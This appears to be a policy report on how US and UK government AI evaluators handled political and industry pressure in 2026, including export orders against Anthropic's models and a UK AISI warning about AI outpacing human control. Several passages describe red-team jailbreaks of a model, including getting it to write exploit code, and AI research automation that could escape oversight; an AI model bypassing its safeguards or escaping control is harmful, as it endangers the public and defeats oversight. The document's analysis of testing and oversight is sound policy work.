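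Later work examines more specific channels of influence. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued that companies' own safety practices, including evaluations, can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the companies control. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how public comments bring evidence to AI regulators. In a 2006 paper, Jason and Susan Webb Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 American federal rules and found that businesses influenced the final text while other commenters did not. Technical guidance may be open to the same influence, because when NIST invites comments on how to measure how much AI helps attackers, developers are commenting on how their own products will be tested.

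Capture is hard to tell apart from honest agreement. OpenAI called for a stronger American centre a week before the White House restricted the centre's reports in June. The company may sincerely want expert testing, and it may also prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator that could block its products. An official who supports the centre because they want expert testing could be helping OpenAI avoid such a regulator without knowing it.

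Groups other than AI companies might also capture a public body. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, universities, health care providers and media companies, which could press a central regulator to protect them from competition. This is a stronger objection to a regulator than to a research institute, because a lobby gains little from capturing a body that cannot restrict anything.

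### Staff who move between developers and evaluators

Hiring from developers makes an evaluator less dependent on what those developers tell it. Someone who has run training at a frontier company knows which records it probably keeps and can ask for them by name. The American centre employs Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, and Transformer reported that many people consider the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. An evaluator that refused to hire such people would avoid some personal conflicts of interest but rely more on the companies' explanations.

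The case against hiring evaluators from AI developers is that they may not be independent of their former employers. They may own shares in the company, and after years there they may have adopted its view of which risks are serious. They may also hope to go back, and because there are only a handful of frontier developers in the world, an evaluator who antagonises one of them loses a large part of the job market.

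Officials who never worked for a developer can leave to join one. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US institute, and Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) credits her tenure with the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. She left in February 2025, soon after the change of president, and later took a job at Anthropic. No public evidence suggests that she favoured the company, and the institute needed an agreement to test Anthropic's models. A waiting period before such moves would protect the public from bias and officials from suspicion, but it would make these jobs less attractive to people who already accept lower pay to do them.

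Evaluators recruit from the security services too. Transformer reported that in September 2025 UK AISI appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as its interim director. Someone with that background has no reason to be lenient with a developer, but may be more willing to keep a finding secret.

### The American centre from April to November 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, and replaced him within days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

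Commerce gave a blander account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose someone else. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve, and the department praised the scientific leadership of his replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. If the Post was right, the White House removed Burns because of his former employer rather than anything he did. Christiano kept his job despite having worked at OpenAI, so the objection was apparently not to developers' former staff in general.

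Transformer found that in May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements the centre had made with Google, Microsoft and xAI only weeks earlier.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre in June to pause public reports on the models it reviewed. The pause was to last while the government carried out Trump's executive order of 2 June, and the centre was to keep testing models for the government's own use. Concern was growing at the time that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

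An episode that summer showed how a company can benefit when the body testing its models goes quiet. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their hacking skills, and lifted them about two weeks later. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic's statement that the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well have been an accurate account of the researchers' view, but the public heard it from the company, which had a strong incentive to choose the most flattering part.

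Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director, and the department expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. The post was still empty in November.

The ban on publishing was narrower than some accounts suggest. The centre kept releasing guidance and reports on Chinese models, although ABC News described it as having stopped publishing its research. In July it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and later that month it published a joint study with UK AISI of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the sort of detail that buyers need. In 41 attempts to attack a widely used browser component, Kimi K3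 never gained full control, whereas the most capable models did so about 20 times on average. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

NIST's list of the centre's publications includes no report on an American model published between June and early December. Part of the reason may be that Chinese developers release their models' weights, so secrecy about those models achieves little. But an agency that publishes the faults of foreign products and withholds those of domestic ones can mislead buyers even if every report is accurate, and American companies benefit from this without having to lobby the testers.

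Findings about censorship and propaganda in Chinese models' answers have reportedly disappeared from the centre's latest reports as well. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about the omission. Khanna (2026) pointed out that Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 had told the centre to study the subject and, "as appropriate, publish evaluations". He gave the department until 1 September to justify the two directors' departures, the deletion of information about testing agreements and the halt to model reports. He also asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. He treats Fall's exit as a removal by the White House, which conflicts with the Commerce Department's account.

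The testing methods were also hard to see. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

On 8 November ABC News published an Associated Press story that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. It is consistent with the earlier account that Cairncross and the president's science adviser would help to manage the centre. Critics feared that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

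This evidence concerns who led the centre, what it could publish and whom it answered to. It does not show that an official changed a test result, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing such a change while results on American models stay unpublished.

### What closeness to the White House might bring

Defenders of the new reporting line argue that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of the summer support the claim about prominence. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's models could do, but the centre's own tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to take them offline. According to Transformer, that decision came out of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary and several business leaders. An evaluator in a distant standards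 agency may be free to reach its own conclusions but have no way to get them to the people making the decision.

The same account also suggests a risk in moving the centre closer to the White House. If business leaders can reach the president, and the president's staff direct the evaluator, companies could influence the evaluator through the White House. The move would then expose the centre to pressure from both companies and politicians.

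British experience suggests that an evaluator can be close to ministers and still publish its findings. UK AISI has belonged to the Cabinet Office since July 2026, and its findings have gone straight to the Prime Minister, but it has kept publishing results about named American models. But no minister has had to defend a British developer of comparable size, so the institute has not yet faced the pressure that its American counterpart faces. The promised gain in funding had not appeared by November, when the centre's regular budget was still $10 million a year.

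### Six safeguards against the events of 2026

The table considers what each safeguard would probably have done if the United States had adopted it before April.

| Safeguard | Burns's removal | Halt to model reports | White House reporting line | Influence of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute for the centre | No effect unless it limited removals | No effect unless it required publication | Harder to justify | Little effect |
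| Fixed term for the director | A reason required, if the term had begun | Director freer to object | Director freer to object | Less fear of losing the job over a harsh report |
| Duty to publish | No effect | Halt unlawful | Altered findings easier to spot | Lenient findings open to criticism |
| Separate funding | No effect | No effect | One less reason to accept it | Worse if companies pay |
| Conflict rules | Could have offered a narrower remedy | No effect | No effect | Reduced |
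| Outside scientific board | Public questions | Public questions | An independent check on results | Reduced, if members have no company ties |

In 2026, officials changed the centre's leaders, publications and reporting line, but nobody tried to abolish it. A statute like the AI Security and Innovation Act would make the centre harder to abolish, but a law that only gave it a name and a list of tasks would still have allowed all three changes.

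Fixed terms address removals more directly. A director whom the government could dismiss only for misconduct would have been hard to remove over a previous job. But if Burns was still being hired, as Commerce maintained, his term would not have begun, and no such rule would have applied to Fall if he left by choice. Senate confirmation doesn't offer much protection by itself either. The Senate confirmed Susan Monarez as director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, but she was removed less than a month after she took office, amid a dispute over vaccine policy (NPR, 2025). Senate confirmation for the head of the FRONTIER Act's new office, which critics wanted, would have provided a public hearing but would not have made the director's position secure.

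A duty to publish would have been the strongest protection against the June order, provided the law left little room for exceptions. The AI Action Plan called for publication only "as appropriate", and that wording did not keep the censorship findings publicly available. A firmer rule could require a public summary of every completed evaluation within, say, 90 days of a model's release, and allow officials to remove only details that would help an attacker. The centre could also keep a public list of the models it had tested. Even if officials withheld a report, readers would know that it existed and could ask for it.

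Separate funding would have changed little in 2026, because nobody used the centre's budget to punish it, but it would strengthen an evaluator's bargaining position. An evaluator with a small budget and a temporary loan has good reason to welcome a powerful patron, whereas one with several years of secure funding could refuse. Fees from developers would provide steady money but bring back the private auditors' conflict of interest. A compulsory levy that Congress set and companies could not withdraw would be safer.

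Conflict-of-interest rules work best against companies' influence on individuals. The White House could also have used them to respond proportionately to Burns's past, such as by barring him from evaluations of Anthropic's models for a year or two. But with so few developers, a director who cannot take part in decisions about Anthropic misses a large share of the work. If senior colleagues came from OpenAI and Google, the group might rarely be able to discuss a result together.

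An outside scientific board could have examined the centre's unpublished work and told Congress whether it was sound, but it could not have kept Burns in his post or published a report that the White House had stopped. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices, already uses outside committees whose proceedings are public. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates accountability in the FDA's oversight of AI medical devices as "strong", partly because of those committees and the FDA's published decision summaries. The ratings are one person's judgement, and the FDA can also withdraw products, not just report their faults. A board for AI would also need members without grants or consulting contracts from developers, and many of the best candidates have them.

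### How accident investigators handle the same pressures

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States, has dealt with companies and politicians for decades. Like UK AISI, it cannot fine a company or order a design change. It also started inside a larger department, the Department of Transportation, in 1967. Congress made it fully independent in the 1970s because its investigators sometimes have to conclude that the department's own regulators contributed to a crash.

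The board relies heavily on the companies it investigates. After a crash, the manufacturer and the airline send engineers, who know the aircraft better than anyone in government. But the board's staff write the analysis, and its members decide on the probable cause. Companies need permission to release information from an investigation. In 2024, the board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company talked to reporters about an inquiry into a panel that had blown off one of its aircraft. A similar rule for AI would have stopped Anthropic from announcing the centre's opinion of its safeguards before the centre did. Such a rule would be fair only if the centre were free to publish.

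Five members run the board for five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The law allows a president to remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump dismissed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term was over. The board kept holding public hearings and publishing its findings, because the law gives those duties to the board as a whole. The American AI centre has a single director and no legal duty to publish. Since July it has had only an acting head, who also runs NIST.

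## Do technical findings change public decisions?

US law requires the Transportation Secretary to respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the National Transportation Safety Board makes to the department. If UK AISI or the US centre finds a serious flaw in a frontier model, no law requires an official to explain what the government will do about it. Governments and developers still acted soon after a test several times in 2026, though it is often hard to tell whether they acted because of the test.

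### Six routes to a decision

| Route | Example | Who must respond | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice to a developer | UK AISI reports a jailbreak before release | Nobody | The developer can release the model, and the public may never hear of the flaw |
| Advice to ministers | UK AISI's letter to Burnham | Nobody | Policy stays the same unless Parliament or the press asks questions |
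| Technical standard | NIST's guidance on testing | Developers, if a law or a customer requires the standard | Careful developers follow it and others do not |
| Threshold in law | The EU's limit of 10²⁵ operations | The developer, automatically | The Commission can fine the developer |
| Formal alert | A warning from the EU's scientific panel | Nobody has to open a case | The Commission keeps the warning on file |
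| Condition of release | China's filing system | The developer and the regulator | The model stays off the market |

A release can go ahead if officials do not act on private advice, a letter or a voluntary standard, unless it requires their approval. An approval requirement gives developers a strong reason to help testers finish quickly, but an agency with too few specialists can delay a safe product simply because nobody has read the results.

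Private advice to a developer is the quickest route and works well when the developer agrees that the flaw is serious. It is little use for a problem that no single company can fix, such as the pace of the whole industry, which is one reason to write to a prime minister instead. Standards take longer, but engineers may keep using them after the minister who asked for them has left. A legal threshold needs no new decision because legislators decided in advance, but the number they chose may be wrong a few years later.

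Evaluators can act on the same finding in several ways. UK AISI could report a weakness privately to one company, find it in other companies' models, and then design a standard test that a regulator later requires.

### The order against Mythos and Fable

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work, while Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale. The same day, Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, wrote on X that the team had jailbroken Fable within a few hours of getting access and, after two more days of work, could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Davies as reporting "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

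On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to either model. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

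A finding by Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, apparently prompted the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Axios reported that Amazon took its concerns to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. It was unclear at the time whether UK AISI's jailbreak also influenced the decision.

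Anthropic argued that the Amazon result was unremarkable. It gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and all eight succeeded. If so, the order took two products off the market while other available models could still do the same thing. Anthropic chose the comparison and had an obvious interest in the conclusion, although outsiders with Amazon's report could repeat the test. Officials could also reasonably have worried about what else the technique might unlock.

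The US centre's own tests seem to have had little influence on the order. Politico, as relayed by Transformer, named seven officials who weighed in on the government's first response, none of them from the centre. Fall, the centre's director at the time, held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

The legal grounds did not fit the technical finding well either. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. One lets the Commerce Department control new technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. A jailbreak test measures how easily a user can defeat a safeguard, but officials also had to judge who was likely to obtain the model and how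 they would use it.

Mayer Brown also considered it new for the department to treat remote use of a model as an export. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department's export bureau had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, asked a court to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

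### How the models came back

Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos again on 26 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that there were more than 100 of them, all American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the withdrawal on the export bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

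By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the US centre had tested the old and new safeguards. The export bureau probably used the centre's results, since both belong to the Commerce Department, but Lutnick credited only the bureau in his statement. There was also political pressure to reopen. Transformer reported that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the President's chief of staff, had pressed the department to work with Anthropic.

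The timing of the order probably depended on Amazon's report, but the order would probably have come even without the US centre's tests. The tests may have mattered more to the reopening, because they gave officials a technical reason to reverse a decision that had cut off American businesses as well as foreign ones. Without them, pressure from Bessent and Wiles might still have produced the same result a few days later.

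Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help them, and computing power for their research, so future findings might reach officials before a launch. But the promise does not require anyone in government to consult those findings, and the lack of such a requirement was the main weakness in June.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

Before GPT-5.6's planned launch on 26 June, OpenAI showed the government what the model could do. At officials' request, the company then limited the release to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described this as voluntary, unlike the order against Anthropic. But Anthropic had just lost two products for two weeks, and OpenAI might have expected similar treatment if it refused.

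TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* traces the request for a staggered release to the offices of the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser. The administration would approve customers case by case. According to Reuters, officials wanted early access to find threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before wide release. OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent. In a blog post quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, it argued that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

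The Commerce Department approved a general release after further government tests, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, and the models went on sale on 9 July after a 13-day delay. Transformer described the US centre as only peripherally involved in the delay and the approval.

It is unclear whether the further tests found anything or led OpenAI to change the models. The first warning about GPT-5.6's abilities came from OpenAI's own preview, so the government might have asked for a delay even without testers of its own. The tests could have shortened the delay by reassuring officials, or lengthened it by giving them more to examine. They may have had no effect on the release date, since the administration and OpenAI were using the same weeks to work out a process for future releases.

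Within a month, the government had restricted one company by order and another by request. Axios reported that officials and companies were negotiating access to powerful models "case-by-case, in real time". The government may have treated the two companies differently because the risks differed, or because of Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon. Outsiders could not check, because the administration had stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments that same month.

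### UK AISI's warning to the prime minister

UK AISI's letter of 29 November concerned the whole industry rather than one model. In it, the institute's directors told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were unsure how far the acceleration would go. The extreme case is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement.

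The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, describes a less extreme current situation, in which AI agents already write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, but people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The institute thought progress could slow down as well as speed up.

The directors' main conclusion was that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained "highly uncertain". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

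Some of the evidence came from the institute's own measurements. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. The growth over a year at each rate is:

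2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3

A fall from eight months to five therefore nearly doubles a year's growth. But the measurements are of hacking, and the conclusion about control depends on three further assumptions. The first is that progress in hacking reflects progress in other fields, including AI research. The second is that using AI in research keeps speeding up progress, and the third is that safety research falls behind even though it can also use AI. UK AISI can measure hacking well, but the third assumption is still mostly a forecast, so "highly uncertain" was a fair description.

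### What Burnham did next

The day after receiving the letter, Burnham answered questions from the Liaison Committee, made up of MPs who chair other committees. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham read out two passages from the letter, including the institute's statements of uncertainty, and released the whole letter that afternoon. No law required publication, so a more cautious government could have kept it private.

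Burnham then proposed four principles for an international agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. And developers should build AI for the public good and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

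Some of the government's response had begun before the letter arrived. The table draws on the transcript and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

| Government action | Relation to the letter |
|---|---|
| Putting AI at the top of the G20 agenda | Burnham had promised this in September |
| Questioning the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind | He spoke to both on 28 November, the day before the letter's date |
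| Another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of public services | The Budget had already provided it |
| Reviewing government cyber defences | The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions prompted it |
| A Cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair | He announced it the day after the letter arrived, but may have decided earlier |
| New international standards from UK AISI | The same |

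Burnham told MPs that the change came from the letter and also from conversations with other leaders and with developers, some of whom had told him that governments needed to intervene. There had also been more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. So he would probably have spoken about AI that week even without the letter, though perhaps less strongly and with less precise evidence.

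The institute probably influenced Burnham more than the four-page letter alone did, and he might have acted differently without it. His office said he had been talking to its staff in the days before the hearing, so the letter may have put in writing what he had already heard. If Britain had no institute, he would have depended much more on the companies' account of their own risks.

The immediate response put no new legal duty on developers. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. His government still planned to pass its cyber bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government also promised an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should cover its own services. Barker reported that on 2 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account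 in case of an attack. These measures could limit the damage from powerful AI, but would not slow or check the automated research the institute had warned about.

In September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne's committee that the government was keeping the full range of interventions "under consideration". Two months later the warning was much more serious, but the government's position on binding rules for developers had changed little.

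### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover companies beyond the reach of British law. UK AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. If governments adopted these standards, the institute's technical work would have an effect well beyond Britain.

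The timetable is slow compared with the trend the institute measured. The leaders' summit in Manchester is in November 2027, about a year after the letter. If the length of cyber tasks kept doubling every five months, it would grow more than fivefold in that time. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit, and the G20 could agree parts of the compact earlier. But G20 declarations are political commitments, so each country would still have to decide how to make developers comply.

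Developers may also resist some of the details. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the laboratories would accept the four principles. Burnham replied that some people in the industry were worried about the lack of guardrails. A company can sincerely want international rules and still object to an evaluator publishing its secrets, so the compact would need to settle what developers may withhold.

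### What developers fixed after state tests

The UK government says its institute, UK AISI, is already helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their models are in wide public use. Developers' documents credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities, but there is less public evidence about the fixes. To show that a test made a model safer, developers would also have to describe what they changed and whether the attack still worked afterwards.

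Fable's new classifier is the best-documented example of a fix, although Amazon made the original finding. Anthropic described the technique, retrained the classifier, measured how well it worked against that technique and let the US centre test the result. It also disclosed that the classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and that blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

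Anthropic had regarded the behaviour as routine defensive work near the edge of what its safeguards were meant to stop. Without the government's order, it would probably have changed those safeguards later or not at all. The government changed the product, but this may have improved safety only slightly if eight other models could do the same thing.

The effect of UK AISI's own jailbreak of Fable is harder to trace. The method had already worked on some tasks with several steps, which sounds more serious than Amazon's result. Anthropic's account of the new classifier concerns Amazon's technique, and it is unclear whether Anthropic also changed its safeguards in response to the institute. Anthropic maintained on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Davies's report of progress towards one is compatible with that, but readers cannot tell how close the institute had come.

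Technical findings may have their most lasting effect when developers reuse them, as OpenAI does with known jailbreaks, because one discovery can then protect several later versions of a model. It is hard to know how many of these weaknesses OpenAI would have found without outside help.

Most published fixes come from cases where the developer and the evaluator agreed, rather than from the disagreements that worried the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. A short public record of each serious finding would reveal those disagreements. It could give the date of the report, the developer's response and the result of a second test, and omit details that would help an attacker.

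### A duty to answer

Requiring ministers to reply to an evaluator's published findings could strengthen the link between those findings and public decisions. British ministers are already expected to reply to parliamentary committees, though they can reject the recommendations. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, for example, gave the government two months to respond to its September report on AI.

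Under a similar rule, UK AISI's scientists would report the facts, and ministers would have to state whether they accepted the findings, what they would do and why. The institute would not become a regulator. In 2025, Kyle promised to keep both Houses informed of its work, but that was a personal commitment, and he is no longer the minister.

A deadline could have made Burnham's response to the November letter more specific, though not faster, since he responded within a day. The institute had warned that current safety techniques might not be adequate for much more capable systems. In a full reply, he would have said whether the government wanted to limit automated AI research until better techniques existed, and if not, what evidence would change its position.

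Two months may also be too long for an urgent finding. If task lengths double every five months, they grow by about a third in two months. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give developers 14 days to answer their auditors, and ministers could meet a similar deadline for the most serious cases. Ministers could still send a vague reply. If they had to answer only published findings, they would also have a reason to discourage publication, so the rule would work best if the institute had to publish its findings.

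In the United States, a duty to explain would have been more useful before the decision than after it. If Lutnick had been required to publish the reasons for his order within a few days, with sensitive details removed, officials would have had to address the US centre's results and the objection that weaker models could write the same exploit.

### Thresholds that trigger a review

Legislators could instead decide in advance which findings require action. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed using the amount of computation in a training run as the trigger, because governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even release. A developer planning a very large run might have to give the regulator a structured argument that the run was safe. Later, regulators could make release depend on independent tests, and demand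 more tests or better safeguards if the results were poor.

A computing threshold is easy to apply but crude. Fable and Mythos used the same underlying model, so both would have fallen on the same side of the threshold even though their safeguards were very different. Exceeding the threshold is therefore a good reason to examine a model, but not to ban it. Belfield also assumed that progress would continue to depend heavily on computing power, and acknowledged that the case would weaken if algorithms improved significantly. Automated research could produce such improvements, and models below the threshold might then become dangerous.

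A threshold for automated research would fit UK AISI's warning more closely. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers how to distinguish ordinary AI development from real self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. A government might order a review when AI systems plan and carry out most of a company's experiments without human approval. It would have to define "most" and "approval" carefully, and it would need access to the company's records to know when the company had reached the threshold.

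Jailbreaks need a different scale. After the June order, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began to draft one based on how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two questions. It might score high for ease of use, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Someone would then have to decide how much weight to give each score. Developers understand the technical side of jailbreaks well but benefit from a low total, so a state evaluator should at least check the scores that decide whether a model stays on sale.

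With an agreed scale, the Commerce Department could still have restricted Fable in June, but it would have had to explain which level of danger the model had reached. The scale would also have made it easier to compare Fable with GPT-5.6. Setting a threshold would still require political judgement, but officials would have to exercise more of it before they knew which company would suffer.

### Researchers and enforcers in one team

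Even when a threshold is clear, someone has to connect the test result to a legal decision. The EU AI Office tries to do this by employing technical staff alongside enforcement officials. Together they can plan a test around the legal question, keep the records a court might later want, and tell a developer what improvement would end the case.

A joint team of testers and export-control staff would need a formal part in the decision, because working in the same department is not enough. The US Commerce Department already had both the centre that tested Fable and the bureau that enforced export controls, yet the tests apparently had little influence on the order. The team's testers could assess what the jailbreak added to existing tools, while the bureau's staff assessed who might use it. The Secretary would receive both assessments before signing an order, unless an attack was already under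 way.

Developers might be less candid with a joint team, as supporters of UK AISI's design warn. A government could reduce this risk by keeping routine research separate and calling in enforcement staff only when a finding passed an agreed level of severity. Developers would then know in advance when enforcement staff would become involved.

Before creating a frontier AI regulator, Britain could start on a small scale by having UK AISI lend specialists to any regulator that has to act on its findings. The institute already works with the NCSC and Ofcom. Lending specialists would help with the security of a telephone network or a power company. It would not help with the automated research that the institute described in November, because Parliament has not yet given anybody the power to act on it.
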